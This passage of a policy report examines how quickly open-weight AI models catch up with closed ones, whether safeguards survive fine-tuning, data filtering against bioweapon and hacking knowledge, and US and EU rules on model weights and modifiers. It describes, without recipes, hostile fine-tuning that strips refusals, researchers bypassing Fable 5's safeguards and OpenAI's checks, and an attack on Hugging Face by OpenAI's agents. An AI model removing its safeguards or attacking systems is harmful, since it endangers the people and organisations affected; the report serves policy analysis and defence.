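| 3 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 60 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

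With the smaller gap and growing compute, even the slowest rate of improvement in methods gives a lag of about half a year, which is within the range of four to eight months. But chip controls may keep Chinese labs from expanding their compute fivefold every year. In that case, methods must be improving faster than Ho and colleagues estimated, or the labs must be getting help from elsewhere. Faster improvement is plausible, since their study came out before the first reasoning models.

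One pair of models in Epoch's data is hard to explain by efficiency gains alone. In May 2025 DeepSeek published an updated R1, which Epoch thinks took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It scored the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released three months earlier and which took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eight times as much. If the compute needed to reach a given score falls threefold each year, that gap should take almost two years to close. However, DeepSeek may have had better methods than Anthropic, and the scores are imprecise.

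Copying may also shorten the lag, which ChinaTalk thinks would be about twice as long without it. The catch-up formula can't test this, because followers get many of their efficiency gains from other labs' publications. For all these reasons, chip counts are a poor guide to how many months one side is ahead.

### Will small budgets catch up?

Better methods help the leader too, as Anthropic points out in defending chip controls. If a new method makes training three times as efficient, a follower with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP can do what used to take 6 × 10²⁵, and a leader with 5 × 10²⁶ can do what used to take 1.5 × 10²⁷. The leader still has 25 times as much compute as the follower.

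Gundlach and colleagues argue that this advantage will matter less and less. Their argument starts from loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so a lower loss is better. In the scaling law they use, a model trained with C operations has a loss of:

loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Each doubling of compute removes about 10% of the loss above that floor, so each doubling lowers the loss by less than the one before.

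They then compare two developers who both start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. The follower never spends more than $1,000 on a model, while the leader multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. For both, chips become 1.4 times as cost-effective each year and methods become 2.8 times as efficient. Putting their figures into the formula gives the following results.

| Years | Leader's spending, as a multiple of the follower's | Follower's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Difference |
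|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | 46 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | 200 million | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The difference peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader keeps increasing its spending, to about $200 billion on one model by the fifteenth year. Gundlach and colleagues find that the result changes little if the leader's spending stops growing earlier.

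Measured in time, however, the follower falls further behind, because its effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's grows 14-fold. The follower takes 9.7 years to reach the loss that the leader reached in five. The argument suggests that a long lag might eventually make little difference to what people can do with their models. It doesn't explain why Chinese labs are only months behind, because the lag it describes keeps growing, and those labs also spend far more than $1,000 and keep increasing their budgets.

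Gundlach and colleagues themselves raise several doubts about whether a small difference in loss means a small difference in ability. Learning arithmetic only slightly improves a model's predictions of the world's text, but it gives the model a new ability. Small differences also compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 20-step task 67% of the time, compared with 36% for a model that gets each step right 95% of the time. In a contest such as hacking, a slightly better model may win most of the time.

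The scaling law also describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Reasoning models learn by trial and error as well, and may acquire skills that no human text contains. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result holds for these models. Their evidence for the result is mixed. Models sold at a fixed low price have moved closer to the best models on one widely used test, but the gap for models of a fixed size has stayed the same or grown.

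The case for convergence is stronger for people who run models but don't train them. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a fixed budget can run a model nine times larger each year, so someone with a small budget can eventually afford to run the best model. They could do so only if its developer published the weights or sold access.

### Training without a data centre

In decentralised training, volunteers could pool their ordinary computers to train a larger model than any of them could afford to train alone, and no single organisation would have to be in charge. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes this from large companies' use of several data centres when one can't get enough electricity. OpenAI and Google used several data centres to train GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 respectively, but each company controlled its whole training run.

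In both cases, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on a different share of the data, and the groups then combine the results. This used to happen so often that it required very fast cables between the chips. Newer methods need up to 500 times less communication, so an ordinary internet connection is fast enough. When INTELLECT-1 was trained this way, the groups exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes.

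By mid-2025 two startups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, had trained models with about 10 billion weights using chips on different continents. Training such a model on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly one eight-thousandth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. These models did worse on tests than ordinary models of the same size. A later one, INTELLECT-2, seemed to do worse than the model it was built from, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to decentralised training.

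The startups hoped to match OpenAI's o3, a leading reasoning model, by the end of 2025. Kryś and colleagues expect big companies to stay ahead, because those companies can adopt any useful method and have far more chips, but they do not forecast how large decentralised runs could become. Even if the gap with Grok 4 shrank tenfold every year, decentralised runs would need almost four years to reach its size.

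Kryś and colleagues think further training an existing model suits scattered computers especially well, so volunteers could download a strong open-weight model and improve it together. A government might then have no company it could order to stop.

The same methods could help one developer hide a large run by dividing it among several cloud companies, so that none of them sees enough computing to exceed a legal threshold. The companies might notice that their customers' machines were exchanging data with one another, but they would have to share customer information to be sure.

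### What a regulator can do in a few months

Few governments can write and pass a law in eight months, let alone four. But a regulator that already has staff and legal powers can test each new closed model as soon as it appears and warn the software companies, hospitals or DNA manufacturers most likely to be affected. Since followers' lag varies so much, planning for four months would be safer than planning for eight.

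Gundlach and colleagues call the period when only large organisations have the best models a "governance window", because a regulator can write rules for those few organisations. They add that the same organisations can use the period to gain power.

Some defences have to work much faster than that. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but hadn't yet delivered them to users. Anyone can download a model that does this, so software makers need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it on people's computers. A regulator could require this of companies that supply hospitals or power grids.

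Not everyone can run an open-weight equivalent of a closed model as soon as it is released. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the frontier within a year. If a closed model with a dangerous new skill comes out on 1 January, an open-weight model with the same skill is likely to appear between May and September, though it may be too large for most people to run without renting servers. Rules for companies that rent out servers would then help until about the following January, when the skill may be available on a good home computer.

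## Can a model be made safe to modify before it is released?

The only limits on a model running on a home computer are the ones already in its weights. If a limit set by the first developer survived fine-tuning and merging, it would apply to every derivative, and no government would need to trace them. A lab could then publish a chemistry tutor without worrying that a stranger would turn it into a weapons adviser.

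### Why refusals come off

Developers mostly teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in training, after it has already learned from some dangerous text. The information remains in the model, so a downstream developer can make it available again by training the model to stop refusing.

Researchers have looked for safeguards that are harder to remove. Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its internal processing when a dangerous topic comes up. Özcan and colleagues also see promise in Tampering Attack Resistance, which adds defences meant to survive later training, and in Deep-Lock, which might encrypt the weights so that only authorised users can modify them. They consider all of this early-stage work. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, and often fewer, have so far defeated such techniques.

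Users can also break safeguards by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their circuit-broken models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the protection soon stopped working. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could disable the protection without noticing.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The alternative is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI or Britain's AI Security Institute, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on the full data and others on filtered versions. They aimed to remove knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless enough to test openly.

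The researchers had a language model list the key terms in about 24,000 specialist documents. Software then searched the training data and flagged documents containing two or more of those terms. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the final stage and restore those that were ordinary science. Filtering increased the computation needed for training by less than 1%.

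Measuring what the filtered models didn't know was difficult because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance.

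Filtered models showed no loss in unrelated abilities such as common-sense reasoning. But the comparison excluded virology and medical genomics because they overlap with what the filter removes. The results therefore don't show how much less useful a filtered model would be to a vaccine researcher.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models still showed substantial resistance, even though this was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on ordinary text didn't restore the knowledge either.

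The 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of the 550 billion each model had trained on. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the main obstacle to be a shortage of good training text, because the test questions and documents they used had cost another team more than $200,000 to prepare, and actually dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

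That obstacle is weaker when people share models, because only one person has to pay to put the knowledge back. If that person publishes the resulting weights, everyone else can download them instead of repeating the work.

The main weakness of filtering is that a model can use knowledge it never learned if somebody includes that knowledge with the question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from biology abstracts and gave the models the relevant abstract with each one, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied text.

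The researchers point out that if a search engine can find the missing information, the user could have found it without the model. This is a good answer for single facts, but it is weaker when the hard part is understanding fifty papers and working out which matter, because a filtered model keeps its general ability to read and reason.

It is uncertain how far the result extends to large models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models tested, which were also text-only, had not been trained as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of their size. A more capable model might work out some of the missing material from related science. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the failure of one attack does not show that others would fail.

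### Facts are easier to remove than skills

Filtering doesn't seem to work for every kind of bad behaviour. Two other teams removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data, and their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better when the behaviour depends on specialist knowledge. Specialist biology consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't easily guess the facts. A model needs no such knowledge to insult someone or agree to a harmful request.

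Hacking is somewhere in between. Some of it is specialist knowledge, such as tricks for getting past a particular defence, but much of the rest is programming. Finding an exploitable flaw and fixing a crash both require understanding how a program uses memory and what it does with strange input. GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into attacks because a fix shows where the flaw was. Practice on programming tasks can also give a model skills that no document filter would catch.

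If developers removed everything useful to a hacker from a model, it would code poorly, and coding is one of the main things customers pay for. So they have tried to remove only its offensive hacking skills.

### What Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba removed

In the autumn of 2026, three of China's leading developers released models with reduced hacking ability, after the Chinese government proposed banning exports of such technology. The three companies did rather different things, though Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* describes the releases as part of one trend.

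| Model | What the developer removed | Access at launch | What the developer reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Cyber-related training data and practice tasks | Online service, with weights promised by 4 November | 81.0% on its own hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the measures |
| Tencent's Hy4 (November) | Material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems | Online service, with weights promised for later | Its own specialists found no sign of higher risk |
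| Alibaba's Qwen4-Max (November) | Material on offensive attacks | Online service, with smaller open versions promised | Its own experts found better defensive skills and more safety against offensive use |

Moonshot's figures are the most informative because they compare the filtered model with an unfiltered version of it. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the test involved finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled environment. If the score is the share of tasks completed, the filtered model failed twice as often as the unfiltered one (19.0% against 9.5%) but still completed about four tasks in five. The filtered model also outscored its predecessor, Kimi K3. Moonshot had removed the hacking material but kept general coding skills, and its other improvements evidently outweighed the effect of the removal.

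Moonshot also applied its filter late. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. Unless Moonshot had already filtered Kimi K3's pretraining data, the new model started with whatever hacking knowledge the old one had. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, the filtered models were never trained on the removed material. Anyone who wants a version without the new filter can download Kimi K3 and post-train it themselves, though few people could afford to do as much post-training as Moonshot.

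TechNode reports that Tencent published the weights of a 770-billion-parameter preview of Hy4 on 28 August. If the preview's training data didn't go through the same filter, an unfiltered version of Hy4 was public two months before the filtered one.

Tencent's filter also shows how hard it is to separate attack from defence. According to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, the filter removed material on penetration testing, in which an organisation pays someone to break into its own systems, and on reverse engineering, or working out how a finished program operates. Security teams do both every day. Narayanan and Kapoor want this kind of testing for schools and hospitals, and a filtered Hy4 will probably be worse at it.

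*Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards* (Singh, 2026) reports that Alibaba sorted its data by the purpose of each task and kept what helps to detect and repair flaws. But Qwen4-Max is a closed model, and withholding its weights is a much stronger safeguard than filtering its data. Alibaba's approach will be properly tested only when the company publishes the smaller versions. Its protections against chemical and biological misuse include additional safety training late in the process, and later modification tends to remove that kind of training.

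Each model came out without outside verification. The Indian Express noted that nobody had independently verified Moonshot's results, and La Opinión's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA con nuevas barreras de seguridad* made the same point about Alibaba's. Sunil and Baptista's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* says Tencent promised to release a report on its safety tests along with the weights.

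Outsiders can test such models, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. A similar test of K3.1 Pro would show how well it hacks. To measure the filter's effect, the testers would also need the unfiltered version, which Moonshot would have to provide. They would then have to train the filtered model further and test it again. The three companies' announced results don't seem to cover that last step, which matters most for open weights.

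Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) reports that Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI-security company Fangcun AI, still thinks removing offensive cyber material strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness. That seems fair if the aim is to make attacks somewhat harder. Moonshot's aim is also modest, since it said only that it didn't want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Read literally, this would permit an open-weight model as good at hacking as Anthropic's restricted Mythos model.

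### Releasing in tiers

When a developer can't remove a dangerous ability, it can still choose who gets the model. Özcan and colleagues propose that openness should depend on how safe a developer has shown a model to be. Most models would stay freely downloadable. If a model exceeded some danger threshold but was useful to science, only researchers whose identity and credentials the developer had checked would receive it. UK Biobank, a large store of medical data, vets the scientists who use it in a similar way. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, where they could run it without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may never be safe enough to publish.

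They want AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds together with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. But specialists may disagree. In 2025 the US National Academies and the RAND Corporation both examined how AI might help someone make a biological weapon. Both concluded that the work still required a lot of expertise, but RAND was far more worried about general-purpose language models. A threshold based on one report could be quite different from one based on the other.

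The vetted tier is also fragile, because one careless or dishonest researcher can leak the weights and make the model effectively open. A sandbox avoids this but limits what researchers can do. Filtering is another way to set up tiers, at least for closed models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a model without dangerous knowledge and keep that knowledge in a separate database that the model could consult only for trusted users. A filtered model can still apply dangerous information it reads, which is usually the main weakness of filtering but is useful here.

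### When somebody else releases the same thing

Özcan and colleagues illustrate the limits of voluntary restraint with two models from 2025. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and kept its weights private. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Claude Opus 4 on a combined measure of general ability. The example is suggestive at best, because a model can be better than another at mathematics but worse at virology. Özcan and colleagues also acknowledge that the scores don't correspond to Anthropic's undisclosed danger tests.

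One unfiltered release is still enough to allow misuse, because a criminal who finds that Kimi K3.1 Pro won't do what he wants can try another model. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. DeepSeek now says it may withhold some weights for safety reasons, but that doesn't affect the models it has already published.

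Restraint by one lab still gives defenders time if that lab is ahead of every other publisher of open weights. But it doesn't help defenders against a determined attacker if an equally capable unfiltered model is already public.

One careful developer can still reduce the risk of accidents such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A company that builds its agents on a model with weaker hacking skills should face less of this risk, even if a rival has released an unfiltered model, because the company isn't using the rival's model.

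Preventing deliberate misuse in biology depends more on timing. Filtering the next model's training data can't remove biological knowledge from models that are already public. It could keep later, more capable models from adding to that knowledge, but only if every lab that publishes such models filters its data before training, when it doesn't yet know how capable its model will be.

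## What American and European rules have achieved so far

A government can set rules for every lab in its jurisdiction, while no lab can make its rivals filter their training data. The US government has tried to control where model weights go and who may use particular models. The European Union instead places legal duties on whoever puts a model on its market, including some who modify existing models.

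### Licences for exporting weights

In its last days, the Biden administration added model weights to the items that need an export licence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a company would have needed permission to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to anyone in any foreign country. Officials would have considered the destination, the model's performance and the recipient's security. The control on weights applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, and another provision extended it to some weights produced abroad.

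The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, chose to regulate weights because the rest of a model is easier to copy. Developers often publish a model's design, or rivals can work it out, but producing the weights takes an enormous cluster of chips. The bureau feared that somebody would steal or divert a copy stored abroad. But it also expected American companies to need servers abroad to serve foreign customers well, so it planned to license foreign storage under strict security rather than forbid it.

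The rule exempted weights that anyone could download, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes. It therefore left out the open models from which most derivatives come and protected only weights that their owners were already keeping secret. The threshold was also too high to cover even a closed model the size of Kimi K3, if the rough estimate given earlier is right that its final training run took about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

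The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that the Trump administration was withdrawing the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, told his staff not to enforce it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Nobody needed a licence under the rule to send weights abroad, so it provides no evidence about whether such licences would have prevented theft.

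### A worldwide shutdown by letter

Thirteen months later the Commerce Department used export law against two named models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 9 June 2026. The two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. On 12 June the company received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

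Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this case the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its business customers would have had the same difficulty, because their software may pass foreign employees' requests to a model without anyone logging in.

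The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the same task to eight other models and that all of them could produce the same demonstration. They included Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the Commerce Department could not have switched off by letter. Anthropic ran these tests while it was trying to get its product back on sale, so they need outside confirmation. If the results are correct, the government withdrew an American model for something that customers could also do with a Chinese one.

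On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether, and access returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted.

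Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. OpenAI came under similar pressure when Washington asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

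The episode shows how much power the US government has over a closed American model. With a single letter, it made Fable 5 unavailable to users in every country within hours, and it won new commitments in less than three weeks without passing a law. It could do this because every user depended on servers run by a company that obeys American orders. Anthropic objected to the lack of a fair and open procedure, not to the government's power to block unsafe releases.

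### Did the order drive customers to Chinese models?

Developers can send requests to hundreds of models through a service called OpenRouter. Between January and June 2026, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on the service fell from 55% to 33%, and DeepSeek took a clear lead, according to the newspaper Dawn. The newspaper links the American restrictions to growing interest in open models.

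The dates don't fit that explanation well. The order came on 12 June, when most of the six months had passed. Singh, in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*, cites a Nikkei Asia figure that Chinese models had at least 30% of business use on OpenRouter in every week since February. Customers also had other reasons to switch. Closed models were getting more expensive, and around the time of the order Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which came close to the best American models on several tests and was free to download.

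Use of the three American companies' models may have grown even as their share of OpenRouter traffic fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. If total traffic doubled in those months, they handled about 20% more requests in June than in January. OpenRouter also attracts developers who want to switch easily between models, and its figures wouldn't include a bank that contracts directly with Anthropic.

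The change from January to June could reflect the order, prices or a good new competitor, so weekly figures would be more informative. If Anthropic's share dropped when its two models became unavailable, Google's didn't, and Anthropic regained only part of the loss in July, the order would be the likely cause.

### Kimi K3 and the Entity List

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 about two weeks after Fable 5 came back, and published the weights on 27 July. Free Systems' *Self-Regulation Meets the Open-Weight Problem* complains that the administration had made Anthropic and OpenAI clear hurdles before releasing their models, while a Chinese model that was about as "dangerous" faced none. The joint British and American tests soon showed that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, so the comparison was exaggerated. The complaint about the rules still stands, because the American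 hurdles didn't apply to Moonshot.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of getting servers with Nvidia's GB300 chip, part of the restricted Blackwell line, and of using more of them in Thailand. He also accused it of running a platform to distill American models, including Fable, on a large scale, and of switching access methods to avoid detection (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

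The dates give some support to Moonshot's denial of distillation, at least for Fable. Fable 5 was available from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, so it had been available for about three weeks in total when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Its answers could hardly have shaped the long pretraining run, but they could have been used in fine-tuning near the end, which may take only days.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions or a place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, for companies that illegally copied American models. American companies need a licence to ship goods, software or technology to a listed firm, and officials will probably refuse it. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy what it needs for its next model.

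It is less clear how a listing would affect the model Moonshot had already published. GZERO Media describes the proposal as a way to cut off American access to Chinese models, but the list restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* quotes its technology editor, who objects that you "can't stop software at the border". Even if American firms stopped using Kimi K3 out of caution, people in other countries could keep using it.

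The government had also been reluctant to use the list. In March 2025 it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which it accused of developing models for the Chinese military, but not DeepSeek, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. Later that year, a committee of several departments approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies. The Commerce Department still hadn't listed them by June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek* (2026). The department had made no additions since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade.

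The department had the legal power and its colleagues' approval, but trade policy held it back. Kessler wanted to avoid provoking China, which dominates the supply of the rare earth minerals that American carmakers and arms manufacturers need. Semafor reported that Beijing had promised to retaliate for any sanctions on its AI companies. A threat to list Moonshot can deter the company only if it believes Washington would accept that retaliation.

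A ban on using Chinese models would also hurt American defenders. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) points out that Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to respond when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. The China specialist Samm Sacks argues that security depends on who owns and operates the server a model runs on, not on who made the model. That is a good answer to the worry that data will reach China, because an American company can run Kimi K3 on its own machines, but it doesn't address the risk that somebody will use the same weights to attack others.

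In August, US officials said they wouldn't test Chinese open-weight models under their new safety framework. CAISI can still examine such models independently, as it did with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, but it can't delay their release.

### When a European modifier takes on the maker's duties

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also write technical documentation. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk. The provider of such a model must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

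Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, somebody who modifies a model can become a provider too. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the one-third threshold is about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A fine-tune that uses 10²² FLOP reaches 0.15% of that threshold. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their rated speed, would finish the fine-tune in seven hours but would need more than six months to reach the threshold. The table adds two cases from earlier sections, on the assumption that Meta trained its 70-billion-weight Llama on 15 trillion tokens.

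| Original model | Original compute (FLOP) | One third (FLOP) | Modification | Share of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative model | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | Fine-tune of 10²² FLOP | 0.15% |
| Llama, 70 billion weights | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek's distillation of R1, about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Merge of two variants | Almost zero |

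DeepSeek's distillation made Llama far better at mathematics, yet it would have had to use about 600 times as much compute to exceed the guidelines' compute cutoff. Scaffolding can't exceed the cutoff because it needs no training. If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the guidelines substitute a third of a fixed threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is still far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

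The rule measures how much compute a modification used, which is a poor guide to how much it changed the model. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study of techniques that improve a finished model, such as fine-tuning and tool use. Most raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. For the illustrative model, 1% is 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3% of the threshold, yet the improvement could match that from training the model with 10²⁶ FLOP from the start.

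Several developers can also exceed the threshold together while each stays below it. If four companies, one after another, each add a tenth of the original compute, the last model has been trained with 40% more compute than the original. None of the four becomes a provider if regulators measure each step separately.

Williams and colleagues suggest that a good criterion should track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to game and not include too many people. The one-third rule excludes almost every small company and hobbyist, and it is fairly easy to apply because a developer knows how much computing it bought. But it tracks risk badly, because someone can remove a model's refusals with a few hundred training examples while using thousands of times less computing than the threshold.

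### Developers with no European office

The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the documents and answers regulators' questions. Developers of free and open models are exempt from this requirement unless the model carries systemic risk. On the estimate above, training Kimi K3 took about three times the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the Act presumes such a risk, so Moonshot would have to meet the full set of duties.

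The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, and order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million, or up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million.

These powers matter more to a foreign developer that has more to lose in Europe. Moonshot sells an online service and was preparing in July to list its shares in Hong Kong at a reported valuation of about $50 billion. An unpaid European fine or a ban from the European market would worry its investors. A volunteer group that publishes weights for free and has no customers or property in Europe could ignore the Commission.

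Under the guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded Europe from its terms to avoid the Act, and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the European company counts as the model's provider and the Commission can fine it. But that company didn't train the model, and may have neither the documents nor the expertise needed to meet a provider's duties.

European rules might also change what foreign labs do elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposite predictions. One is that developers will sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more paperwork. The other is that European standards will spread because safety measures built into a model are too expensive to vary by market. It seems more likely that documentation will differ by market and that changes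 to training will spread. Even if they spread, European standards will have limited value for open-weight models, because downstream developers can remove the safeguards.

### Should regulators pursue the people who modify models?

The EU could lower its threshold and regulate many more modifiers directly. Williams and colleagues, who study the problem for Europe and Britain, say a regulator might require modifiers to register before changing a powerful model, update its documentation, test it for new dangers and report incidents. The regulator could then act against a risky modification without waiting for the original developer, and from registration alone it would learn more about who is modifying which models.

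The drawback is that regulators would have to supervise thousands of developers, many of them start-ups for which a safety assessment is a serious expense. Some would leave the market, and others would ignore the rules because nobody was likely to check. A developer who modifies a model without knowing enough about the original may also be unable to comply with the law.

Rules could also make the original developer responsible for what others may do to its model. The developer could test how easily fine-tuning removes the safeguards, check the identity of customers who want to modify the model, and leave a safety margin for improvements that others are likely to make. It could also watch for customers who fine-tune on chemical weapons data and cut them off. Such monitoring isn't perfect even for closed models. In one study that Williams and colleagues cite, researchers used OpenAI's own service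 to train GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions, and the company's checks didn't detect it.

Most of that list is useless once a developer releases a model's weights openly. The developer can still test the model beforehand and prohibit some uses in the licence. But Laufer and colleagues found that developers who publish derivatives on Hugging Face often change the licence.

Instead of passing new rules for modifiers, governments could publish advice or clarify when a victim can sue the person who modified a model. Courts can deal with harms that no regulator foresaw, but only after someone has been hurt.

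Williams and colleagues recommend publishing voluntary guidance first. Any new law for original developers should then require them to prepare for modifications to their models, and governments should add duties for a small group of modifiers if serious risks remain. They found surprisingly few verifiable cases of modifications causing harm, perhaps because the cause is hard to prove. The small number of cases is a reason not to burden thousands of small companies yet.

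Williams and colleagues' order of priorities suits closed models better than open ones. When the original developer is OpenAI, a regulator can put most of the responsibility on a company it can reach. When a European start-up modifies the weights of a foreign lab that ignores European law, a European regulator can easily reach only the start-up. Europe may therefore need to impose duties on some modifiers sooner than Williams and colleagues propose.

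### What twenty other jurisdictions have done

Most governments are in Europe's position or a weaker one, because the leading labs are in other countries. Schwab and colleagues examined the EU and nineteen countries, including Britain, India, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, none of which had a frontier developer. They searched the texts in force or under discussion by 30 July 2026 for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting or monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents.

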